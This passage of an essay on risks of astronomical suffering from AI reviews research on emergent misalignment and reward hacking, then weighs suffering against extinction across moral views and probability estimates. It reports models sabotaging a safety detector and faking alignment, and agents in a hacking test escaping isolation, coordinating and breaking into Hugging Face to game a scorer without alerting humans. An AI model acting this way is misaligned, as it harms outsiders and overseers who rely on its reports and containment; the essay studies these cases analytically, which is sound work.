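In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of computer code. In each example, a user asked for help and received code with a security hole that the answer did not mention. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The journal version, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates as high as 50% for some models.

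In the control experiments, training on the same amount of secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. So the insecure code alone did not cause the change. One explanation is that the model had learned to act like someone who would secretly sabotage a customer.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found internal evidence for this. The researchers compared a model before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Several of the features that changed corresponded to misaligned characters, and one "toxic persona" feature was especially influential. Turning it up made an ordinary model misaligned, and turning it down in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment.

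A model could have learned such characters from stories. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adjusting single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

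These findings add to the doubt about the low-risk left end of Tomasik's curve, because when these models go wrong, they resemble human villains more than paperclip maximisers. However, the models mostly gave short answers to questions, and answering like a tyrant does not show that a model would govern like one.

Researchers have also proposed alternatives to the persona explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still disputed, with some researchers emphasising the intent implied by the training data and others the training process itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training harms a model's answers to some questions more than others. The model's internal activity before that training partly predicted which questions it would answer badly, which suggests that fine-tuning brings out existing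 weaknesses.

### How solid is the effect?

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, but not reliably. In a strong case from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent misalignment in only two. Both results can be right, because a model may become severely misaligned in one training run and not in the next.

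The affected models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* had more than 200 billion parameters. Across the twelve models tested, larger ones tended to show stronger misalignment (a correlation of 0.67). This is worrying if the pattern continues in more powerful systems, though twelve models are a small sample.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and calls the effect "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implies. Its experiments did produce misalignment, but small changes in the training data made a large difference. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this apparent cure came from the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned as the training data changed. These results are a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's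 finding that a small amount of harmless training data can reverse the problem.

The rate of misalignment is also hard to measure. A second AI usually grades the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing this judge or the cut-off score substantially changes the measured rate for the same answers. The usual score doesn't separate hostility from a general loss of ability, so a model that recommends a dangerous dose because it has become worse at medicine could count as misaligned alongside one that praises dictators.

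Several remedies reduce this misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered their narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of their performance on the task. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Steering the Llama model's internal activity towards honesty roughly halved its rate of misaligned answers, from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

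A remedy can also hide part of the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work on three remedies that developers use in practice. All three made misalignment rarer, but it still appeared in response to particular prompts, some of them harmless. A system with such triggers could pass its safety tests and then misbehave in use. When a single failure might be permanent, that possibility matters more than the average rate of misalignment.

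### From cheating to sabotage

Betley's team chose its bad examples deliberately, but a developer can produce something similar by accident. Much of modern AI training consists of giving a model tasks and rewarding it for passing an automatic check. Sometimes a model learns to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what can happen when a model learns to cheat in training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to pretend to be aligned and to cooperate with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study,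 it built a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversation but left it misaligned when it was programming.

The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which Anthropic did with instructions called "inoculation prompts". The model still cheated, but it became much less deceptive and destructive in other situations. Strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against orders learns to be the sort of system that breaks rules.

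*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both the effect and the remedy in a simple open-source training environment. It also tested an alternative remedy, which was to first train the model on invented documents meant to instill a belief with the same protective effect. Tests suggested that the model had absorbed the belief, yet learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. A model's apparent beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

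The behavior in these studies comes closer to bad aims than emergent misalignment does, because sabotaging a safety tool requires some planning. But the aims concerned cheating, deception and avoiding detection. They are closer to the standard account of a misaligned AI, in which people lose control, than to a wish to make anyone suffer.

### Would a model pay to hurt someone?

A more direct way to look for spite is to let a model give up points in a game to harm another player. Economists have long run such games with people, and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) adapts them for AI. In one game, two players start with 100 points each and decide whether to give the other player 50, which the game doubles. The model is told that it gave 50 points and its partner gave nothing, leaving it with 50 points and the partner with 200. It can then do nothing, or give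 up 6 points to take 30 from the partner.

A model that pays to reduce another player's earnings might be spiteful, but it might also be enforcing a fairness rule, reducing inequality, or repeating what people did in published versions of the game. *Outraged AI* (2025) argues that language models let emotion outweigh cost when they enforce fairness. Even if that is right, the claim is about punishing someone who has behaved badly. A test for spite would need a partner who had done nothing wrong and was no richer than the model. A test for cruelty would also need to offer two equally expensive ways to stop a rival and check whether the model chose the more painful one.

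Punitive tendencies still matter for threats between AIs, because an AI willing to accept a loss for revenge would be more likely to carry out a threat that had failed. But losing 30 points in a game does not hurt anyone, and a model that can detect this may behave differently when real harm is possible.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of AI agents causing real harm on their own initiative occurred in July 2026, and it appears to have involved very little malice. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way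 to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached private databases and code.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat by calculating the flags, without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. To fool the scorer, they looked for records stored at Hugging Face that might show how it worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so any of the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the calculated flag.

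METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
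| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60% of them was to understand or reach the scorer. The list does not include a wish to damage Hugging Face or hurt its users. These figures are rough because METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning and did not have time to check the results carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behaviour.

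Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part after concluding that it was malicious. Another wanted to email a researcher to ask for data, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulative. Such doubts rarely stopped the agents for long. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because the task was impossible and "peers" were doing it. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

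The agents helped others working on the same test but gave much less weight to the company they were attacking. Their behaviour was not simply selfish, since some gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the group, occasionally under pressure from agents with more time left.

This fits the account of harm through indifference much better than a sign flip. The agents pursued a score and harmed outsiders in the process, as a farm harms animals to produce cheap meat. It is an open question whether the agents' scruples would have stopped them from causing pain if that had been a useful way to learn about the scorer. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced this behaviour.

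Anthropic also had break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In its later assessment, the company could not identify a single root cause, and its pre-release checks had not revealed such serious misalignment. Developers may therefore learn about a dangerous tendency only after a system has acted on it.

### From bad answers to a plan

In simulations of models from six developers in the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) distinguished two ways a model can do harm: harmful compliance, in which it carries out a harmful request, and agentic misalignment, in which it acts on motives of its own. Harmful compliance could serve a cruel ruler. Most of the routes by which a mistaken goal leads to suffering require something closer to agentic misalignment that persists across more than one answer.

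A misalignment rate does not measure how long a bad aim lasts. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and a model has a 20% chance of acting on the same cruel aim at each one. If the steps are independent, the model will act on that aim at all ten about once in ten million attempts. If the model instead has a 20% chance of adopting a cruel persona at the start and keeps it throughout, it will do so in one attempt out of five. Tests that ask a single question can't distinguish these cases. The Hugging Face agents did pursue an aim for days, and hundreds of them coordinated their work, but that aim was to pass a test.

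The evidence on lasting aims therefore concerns scores, while the evidence on cruelty is mostly short texts. To cause suffering on the scale of all the atrocities in history, a system would need a lasting aim that either required suffering or ignored it. It would also need control over billions of people, or the ability to create minds that can suffer. No system in these experiments or incidents had anything close to that level of control.

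Observers would find it harder to rule out that an AI had created minds. Investigators could read what the Hugging Face agents wrote and count the files they took, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a program can suffer. If an indifferent AI began running large numbers of programs that can suffer, its logs might look like those of ordinary computing.

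## Would mass suffering be worse than extinction?

The third premise of the scale argument is that a future full of suffering could be about as bad as human extinction, or worse. Sotala and Gloor argue by analogy that because some lives are worse than death, some futures may be worse than extinction.

### Lives that people rate below death

In 2016, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern published the hospital survey behind this analogy. They interviewed 180 patients aged 60 or over at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, all with serious illnesses such as advanced cancer or heart failure. Rubin explains the method in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post from CHIBE, a research centre at the university. The patients rated one condition at a time on a five-point scale from "worse than death" through "neither better nor worse than death" to "much better than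 death".

According to The Irish Times' *What health conditions do people rank as worse than death?*, about 70% of patients rated incontinence, dependence on a breathing machine and being unable to get out of bed as at least as bad as death. About 60% said the same of constant confusion, and more than half said it of needing a feeding tube or round-the-clock care. These shares include patients who thought the condition and death were equally bad, so Sotala and Gloor overstate the result when they write that a majority considered such conditions worse than death.

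Rubin warns against taking the answers literally. Someone who hears only the word "incontinence" may forget everything that would still be good about life. People also often adapt to conditions they thought they could never bear.

The survey is also weak evidence about suffering. Most patients thought constant moderate pain was better than death, and dreaded debility and loss of control instead. *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia* bears more directly on pain. Almost all the professionals interviewed for it considered suffering that nobody can relieve worse than death, and all of them could think of patients who they felt were worse off than dead, although they were judging other people's lives rather than their own.

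Such judgements also depend on circumstances. In the survey *Does context matter?*, respondents in Australia considered 15.5% of the health states on a standard list worse than being dead, compared with 5.3% in Ireland and 12.2% in the UK. These shares at least doubled when the question added that the patient had three months to live and little support. For *PP76 "It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced"*, Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in Ghana. Some would choose death partly to spare their families the cost of care, so they were not only judging how the life would feel.

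So it seems safe to say that some lives are worse than death. But none of these studies measured how much worse, which we would need to know to compare mass suffering with extinction.

### From one person to a civilisation

If everyone in a hellish future would rather die than go on living, that judgement extends easily from one person to the whole civilisation, because nobody has to weigh one person's happiness against another's pain.

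Most imaginable futures contain both happiness and suffering. The analogy between a person and a population is harder to apply to these futures, because a patient who endures a painful treatment also enjoys the extra years of life it brings, while people in torment get nothing from the happiness of strangers.

Ordinary people don't seem to put much weight on whether happiness and suffering fall on different people or are mixed within each life. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people where happiness feels like falling in love and unhappiness feels like torture. One group read that each person is always happy or always unhappy. The other read that everyone has the same mixture of both. The researchers asked how much happiness the world would need to be better than no world at all. On average, the first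 group wanted 75.6% of the people to be happy, and the second wanted people to be happy 75.0% of the time. This shows how people judge populations, but they could be wrong to judge a population like a single life.

Extinction also differs from a person's death because it kills everyone alive and prevents later generations from existing. The deaths are bad on almost any view. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is also bad that happy people never come into existence, and most of the disagreement about the third premise comes from that debate.

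### What different moral views conclude

Sotala and Gloor explain that a classical utilitarian may accept a tormented minority, or even an unhappy majority for a time, if enough happiness outweighs the suffering. An unhappy majority across all time is never acceptable, because there is not enough happiness to outweigh it. Theories that add up other goods, such as satisfied preferences or friendship, lead to similar conclusions, since people in torment rarely have much of those either.

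Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. What they conclude depends on how much more. One formula that fits the idea gives a life with welfare w the value

1 − e^(−kw),

where a larger k means more priority for the worse off. If a happy life has a welfare of 1 and a tormented life has −1, it takes e^k happy lives to make up for one tormented life. That is about 3 lives if k is 1, and about 22,000 if k is 10. But with a k of 10, a small benefit to a tormented person also counts 22,000 times as much as the same benefit to someone whose life is neutral, which is far more priority than most people would give.

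Another common view is that morality is about making existing people happy, not creating new happy people. Someone who holds it would rather help a million existing people in pain than create ten million happy ones. On this view, extinction would still be terrible for everyone it killed, but the absence of future happy generations would be no loss. The existence of new people in torment would be a very great evil, however many happy people lived alongside them.

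This view is hard to state without contradiction. Suppose that adding Ann to the world at a happiness of 5 makes the world neither better nor worse, and that adding her at 8 doesn't either. Then the two worlds with Ann should be equally good, yet Ann is better off in the second and nobody is worse off. Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by holding that a new life is neutral if it contains no suffering or frustrated desire and bad otherwise, which implies that nearly every birth in history was bad.

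Others hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a splendid city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and many readers feel that the people who leave are right. One problem with this view is deciding where torture begins. Most people would agree that it is worse for a thousand people to suffer a slightly milder torture than for one person to suffer the original. If we repeat that step enough times, we must conclude that slight headaches for an enormous number of people are worse than one person's torture. Avoiding this conclusion requires a point at which a tiny difference in pain matters more than any number of people.

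On an older view, found in Epicurus and Buddhism, happiness is simply the absence of suffering. Pleasure is good because it takes our minds off hunger, boredom and worry. An empty universe would contain no suffering, so on this view it would lack nothing.

Rights-based theories are the hardest to classify on this question. Tormented minds may have a right to decent treatment, or to some control over their lives, and they lose that control if they cannot escape. People who never exist have no rights, so their absence wrongs nobody, but an AI that killed everyone would violate eight billion people's right to life. If violations can be added up, tormenting 10^15 people would be far worse, but many defenders of rights refuse to add them up.

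The table compares each type of outcome with a quick extinction. It assumes so much suffering that the eight billion deaths hardly affect the result.

| Moral view | Happy majority, tormented minority | Unhappy majority for a time | Unhappy majority across all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Usually better than extinction | Better if enough happiness follows | Worse |
| Priority to the worst off | Depends on how much priority | Depends on how much priority | Worse |
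| Creating happy people is no gain | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Torture cannot be outweighed | Worse | Worse if anyone's suffering amounts to torture | Worse |
| Happiness is the absence of suffering | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Rights-based theories | Depends on whether violations add up | Depends on whether violations add up | Depends on whether violations add up |

### How many happy lives offset one life of agony?

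Views that allow any trade at all can be compared by a single number. Let R be the number of happy lives needed to offset one life of agony. A future with 10^20 happy lives and 10^15 tormented ones then has the value

10^20 − R × 10^15,

which is negative only if R is greater than 100,000.

The tormented people in this future would outnumber all humans born so far by more than 8,000 to one. Even so, someone who thinks 10,000 happy lives make up for one life of agony should consider this future as a whole enormously good.

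The same threshold applies if we start from a happy future and ask which loss is greater. Extinction would remove 10^20 happy lives. Adding 10^15 tormented lives would subtract the equivalent of R × 10^15 happy lives, so the two losses are equal when R is 100,000.

The invented futures that illustrated the three outcome types have much lower thresholds:

| Future | Worse than nothing if R is greater than |
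|---|---|
| 10^20 happy lives and 10^15 tormented ones | 100,000 |
| Vast, rich civilisation that neglects one group | 1,000 |
| Vast dark age, then recovery | 45 |
| Vast civilisation, permanently hellish | 1/9 |

The third premise is easy to defend for the permanently hellish civilisation. Nearly everyone accepts it in that case, including a classical utilitarian with an R of 1. For the rich civilisation, defending it requires either an R above 1,000 or the view that no amount of happiness can compensate for agony.

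R also determines how much worse than extinction a hellish future could be. Suppose that 10^20 people could all be happy or all be tormented. Compared with the happy future, the tormented one is twice as bad as extinction if R is 1, and 101 times as bad if R is 100. The claim that such a future would be a million times worse than extinction is true only if R is about a million.

Two people can disagree about R without disagreeing about ethics. R depends partly on how much more intense agony is than happiness, which looks like a question of fact, and partly on how much moral weight a given amount of each deserves. A classical utilitarian who believes agony is 1,000 times as intense as ordinary happiness has an R of 1,000.

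*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* suggests a way for people to estimate their own R. They imagine an otherwise happy society in which 100 people suffer extremely, and decide how large the society would have to be before they would want to create it. Dividing that size by 100 gives roughly their R. According to the essay, the answer will depend on how the question is worded and on whether the happiness and suffering belong to the same person.

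### Is happiness as cheap to produce as pain?

Some people set R high because, in their experience, the worst pain seems far more intense than the greatest pleasure and much easier to cause. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argues that this is true of evolved animals but may not hold for designed minds.

Shulman imagines computers built to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and others built to produce as much pain as possible, which he calls dolorium. Let H be the pleasure per joule from hedonium, and D the pain per joule from dolorium. By default, Shulman expects that H = D. Both pleasure and pain need connections to memory, decisions and conscious reflection, so he sees no reason for one to take more computing than the other.

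Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure because a deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single mating adds only a few. Designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy this imbalance. If Shulman is right, a hedonistic utilitarian could be satisfied with a future with only moderately more hedonium than dolorium.

In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so there may also be far more ways for a mind to feel bad than good. He added that stimulating a nerve is enough to cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that an injury happens in one place, where a nerve can detect it, whereas most good things are harder for a body to identify. He argued that evolution therefore gave pain a more direct connection, and that an artificial mind wouldn't need the same wiring.

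In a reply to Shulman, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the equation means anything. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. Nobody can answer, because nobody knows what a unit of either would be. One proposal is to measure pleasure and pain by counting the smallest differences a person can notice. It is unclear how this would work for a fish, let alone a computer, and a machine that maximised such differences might not seem to us to suffer especially badly.

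Knutsson also distinguishes the total amount of pleasure or pain from its intensity. Hardware built to maximize total pleasure might produce a great many mild pleasures, and the worst pain could still be far more intense than the greatest pleasure. Shulman also leaves out the effort of designing the hardware, and machines that produce pain may be easier to invent than machines that produce pleasure.

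The objection about units is strong, but it applies equally to people who are sure that pain outweighs pleasure. If pain and pleasure have no common unit, the claim that agony is 100,000 times as intense as happiness has no more meaning than H = D, and anyone who uses an R that high must defend it as a moral judgement.

Shulman's argument also assumes that pleasure is what makes a life good. Someone who thinks a good life needs friendship, knowledge and freedom may expect it to be harder to create than a life of misery, which needs only pain. But once somebody has worked out how to create a good life, copying and running it might take no more energy than copying and running a bad one.

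### The wish to go on living

Critics of very high values of R can point to how people treat their own lives. Suppose I face a chance p of spending the rest of my life in agony, and will otherwise be happy. If R applies to my own future, going on is worthwhile only if

1 − p > R × p,

that is, only if p is less than 1/(R + 1). With an R of 100,000, I should prefer a painless death tonight to anything above a one in 100,001 chance of such agony. Hardly anyone thinks like this, and people with far worse prospects want to live.

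Defenders of suffering-focused views can answer that evolution would have made us want to live whether or not our lives contained more pleasure than pain, because animals that wanted to survive left more offspring. The wish to go on living is therefore poor evidence that life is worth its risks.

Critics respond that evolution explains our horror of pain in the same way, because animals that dreaded injury also left more offspring. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish to live, it should also discredit the conviction that agony outweighs almost everything else.

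One suffering-focused reply is to deny that pleasure and pain are two ends of a scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that people act mainly to satisfy needs and desires that bother them, and less to reach a positive state beyond contentment. If a perfectly content person lacks nothing, there may be no pleasure as far above neutral as the worst agony is below it, in humans or in any other mind. This defence of the asymmetry doesn't rely on our horror of pain, but it does require believing that falling in love, or hearing a favourite piece of music, is only a relief from something.

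I think a better reply is that evolution explains why we feel pain, and why it can be so intense, without making it any less bad for the person who feels it. The explanation therefore doesn't cast doubt on the claim that agony is terrible. It could still cast doubt on the exchange rate R, because judging how much happiness would make up for agony means comparing the two, and evolution may well have biased our comparisons. The bias could make R too high or too low. Shulman notes that nobody has experienced pleasure as intense as hedonium's might be, but nobody has experienced the corresponding pain either.

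Accepting a risk for oneself is also different from imposing it on others. I may decide that my own life is worth a small chance of agony, but it doesn't follow that I may create 10^20 people, knowing that 10^15 of them will suffer that agony.

### What the public thinks

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants in all. The result of the first, about falling in love and torture, was that about three quarters of the people would have to be happy, which suggests an R of roughly 3. But the participants may only have thought torture is more intense than falling in love, in which case they could still have been giving equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering.

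The second experiment used a symmetrical scale to try to rule this out. The scale ran from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable, with mild feelings at −1 and +1. The 356 participants, again American, each judged one of four worlds. The last column shows the share a person would require if they took the scale literally and gave both sides equal weight.

| World | Average share of happy people required | Share required with equal weight |
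|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72% | 50% |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 65% | 50% |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1% |

Participants wanted a clear majority of happy people in every world, but they hardly adjusted for intensity. When the suffering was 100 times as strong as the happiness, they asked for fewer happy people than giving the two equal weight would require, and when it was 100 times weaker, they asked for far more. Many of them seem to have been expressing a sense that a decent world has mostly happy people in it, so an R of 3 is a doubtful guide to how they would trade happiness against agony.

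In other experiments, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which counts against the idea that most people regard new happy lives as neutral. According to *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, a published review, they also thought adding a happy person was as good as adding an equally unhappy person was bad. The reviewer, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in this result because he expects people's answers to depend on the options they are given. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics* argued that people asked about a new life find it very hard to think only of the new person, and may be judging how the birth affects parents and society.

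Some of the answers are hard to defend on any theory. Participants cared about average happiness as well as the total, and preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average. By that standard, adding people who suffer slightly less than everyone else would improve a future full of extreme suffering. Participants gave more weight to the total when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

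People demand much more happiness when they imagine causing the suffering themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a survey that asked people under what conditions they would push a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one.

Caviola and colleagues also describe a small earlier study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, who asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain. In the first version, another person would get ten minutes of equally intense pleasure in return. In the second, ten people would get one minute each. All 14 refused. When asked how much pleasure would change their minds, nobody named less than 800 minutes in the first version, and all but one said no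 number of people would be enough in the second.

A sample of fourteen people is too small to prove much, but the contrast with the other answers makes sense, because someone can think one world is better than another and still refuse to bring it about. None of these studies asked about astronomical numbers, where people's sense of scale is probably worst.

### Risking agony for other people's happiness

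The difference between judging a world and bringing it about is central to Knutsson's later work. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), he compares astronomical suffering, extinction, missing happiness and what he calls personal disasters, such as a serious illness. He asks when it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk, rather than multiplying lives by an exchange rate.

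He argues that exposing a person to risk is harder to justify if the possible harm is great, if the person hasn't consented, and if somebody else would benefit. It is harder still if the one who benefits is the one who decides. It is especially hard to justify for the sake of a "pure benefit", meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad.

Knutsson illustrates this with a driver taking a badly injured passenger to hospital. The driver is justified in speeding a little, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, because it could save the passenger from chronic pain. But it would be wrong to put pedestrians in the same danger only to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

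Knutsson then divides extinction into its parts. The deaths, and any suffering on the way, are personal disasters, and ten billion of them are worse than ten million. The absence of happy future generations is the absence of a pure benefit, which he doesn't consider a disaster, just as he doesn't consider it a disaster that a lifeless planet stays lifeless. Some people would add the loss of something larger than individuals, such as a culture or civilisation itself. He doubts that such things have value in themselves, and compares accepting agony for their sake to sacrificing innocent people for national glory.

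Astronomical suffering would consist of an enormous number of personal disasters, possibly more intense than any so far. If people settle space to create a great happy civilisation, they expose future beings to that danger without their consent. The victims could never have benefited from the risk, because a hellish future and a happy one would differ so much that different individuals would exist in each.

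Knutsson concludes that people should generally limit efforts to prevent extinction to those that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it. This claim concerns which risks people may take, and doesn't by itself make extinction a goal.

Knutsson's analysis explains why someone might refuse to create the future with 10^20 happy lives even with an R well below 100,000. But it relies heavily on the idea of a pure benefit, which has few clear examples in everyday life. Driving to a concert puts pedestrians at some risk of terrible injury, and few of us object. Knutsson could say that a concert relieves boredom, and he does say that entertainment need not be a pure benefit. But if even a concert isn't one, we can learn little about how to treat pure benefits from our ordinary judgements about risk.

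The point about consent applies to having children as well as to settling space. Any child might have a life of agony, no child agrees to that risk beforehand, and on Knutsson's account a happy life is a pure benefit. He says himself that never creating someone is an exceptionally effective way to spare them disaster. Most people still think it is acceptable to have children, so they must believe that a good chance of a happy life can justify a small risk of a terrible one, even for somebody who had no say.

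## How likely are such outcomes?

The last premise of the scale argument is that astronomical suffering is likely enough to matter when people decide what to work on. Nobody can estimate this likelihood from past cases, because there haven't been any. It helps to ask three questions. How likely is a misaligned AI to take control of the future? If it does, how likely is severe suffering on a large scale? And if there is such suffering, how likely is it to be astronomical?

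### Multiplying three guesses

The chance of the whole chain is the product of the three probabilities. The numbers below are invented.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes control of the future | 20% | 20% |
| Severe suffering follows on a large scale | 10% | 2% |
| The suffering is astronomical | 10% | 0.2% |

If an AI has a 20% chance of taking over, and a takeover has a 1% chance of leading to astronomical suffering, the chance of that outcome is one in 500. Someone who assumes that a takeover would always lead to such suffering overestimates the risk a hundredfold.

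The third probability depends heavily on what happened earlier. An AI that controlled many stars and found suffering useful would probably create it around most of them, so the probability would be close to 100%. If the AI never left Earth, the probability would be close to zero under the historical definition.

Modest disagreements about each step also produce a large disagreement about the overall probability. Tripling all three probabilities raises it to 5.4%, and dividing them all by three lowers it to less than 0.01%.

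Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* gives another reason for care. The essay is about catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, not suffering, and it argues that "means are misleading" when someone multiplies probabilities that could be wrong by orders of magnitude. For example, if the 10% in the second step is an average of two equally believable values, 0.1% and 19.9%, and the same is true of the third step, there are four equally likely combinations. The total is about 0.004% or less in three of them and about 0.8% in the fourth. The average is still 0.2%, but nearly all of it comes from the fourth combination.

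This calculation treats the two steps as independent. If one unknown fact determines both, such as whether efficient machine workers feel pain, both values are high or both are low, and the average doubles to 0.4%.

The chain also leaves out suffering that happens while people are in charge. A cruel ruler might own a perfectly obedient AI, or a society might treat digital workers the way ours treats chickens. The chance of such futures would have to be added to the 0.2%. DiGiovanni concludes that aligning AI with human intentions seems neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks.

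### Many ways to fail

The usual argument that astronomical suffering has a substantial chance of happening is that a good future needs many things to go right together, while a bad one needs only one thing to go wrong. In a 2017 online discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk on s-risks, one participant said that a very good future requires people to get rid of most pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness and early death. The same participant said that sadistic programmers, a failure of AI safety or a totalitarian takeover would each be enough to cause a terrible one.

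The argument looks strong when worked through with example numbers. If a good future has ten independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is only about 35%. If there are ten independent routes to mass suffering, each with a 2% chance of happening, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of them happens.

But most of the 65% of futures that miss a requirement are not hells. Many contain no people, and others contain people who are lonely or bored. The requirements also may not be independent. The same participant granted that an AI with the right values would meet all of them, but insisted that getting those values right is itself a task with many parts.

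The total also depends heavily on the 2% figure. If each of the ten routes has a chance of one in 100,000, the total is only one in 10,000. We can learn little from a long list of routes until somebody estimates how likely each one is, and anyone can lengthen the list without changing the danger by splitting an entry in two. For example, "An AI tortures simulated people" becomes two routes if we distinguish simulations on Mars from simulations on Venus.

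People do make this mistake, or come close to it. One reader of a published map of future scenarios said they treated all the scenarios as roughly equally probable because they knew so little about them. The person who drew the map had already warned against reading it as a forecast, because it was deliberately focused on what could go wrong.

A more abstract version of the argument is based on the number of possible arrangements of matter. Far more of them would contain strong suffering than anything people value highly, so a process indifferent to both is supposedly more likely to produce suffering by accident. But arrangements with no minds vastly outnumber both kinds. An AI also doesn't pick arrangements at random, just as builders usually end up with a house even though there are many more ways to pile up the bricks.

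Another point in the 2017 discussion was that even a bad writer can invent a convincing dystopia, while hardly anyone can describe a convincing utopia in detail. This is true, but it may be due more to fiction's need for conflict than to how likely each future is.

The best evidence on this side is factory farming, which DiGiovanni notes grew out of the same Industrial Revolution that plausibly improved the average human life. It supports a fairly high probability for the second step wherever the beings in charge profit from minds they don't care about. But it is a single precedent, and the humans who created it had no way to make meat without animals.

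DiGiovanni also draws a more hopeful conclusion from the contrast between good and bad futures. If only a few things produce the worst outcomes, preventing them may be easier than fully solving alignment or securing a utopia.

### The plain, the peak and the pit

Another participant in the 2017 discussion pictured the superintelligences people might build as a landscape. Most of it is a flat plain, where the AI simply kills everyone. A tall, sharp peak stands for an AI with exactly the right values. Around the peak is a pit, "astronomically deeper" than the peak is high, for AIs whose values are almost right, which is the case Tomasik calls a near miss.

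According to this commenter, we should compare the pit with the peak and ignore the plain. People who try to build a good AI leave the plain for the peak and might fall into the pit on the way. If trying is more likely to lead to the pit than the peak, the commenter would rather stay on the plain.

We can put this in symbols. Let the peak be worth 1, the plain 0 and the pit −D. If trying leads to the peak with probability p and to the pit with probability q, it beats staying on the plain when

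p > D × q.

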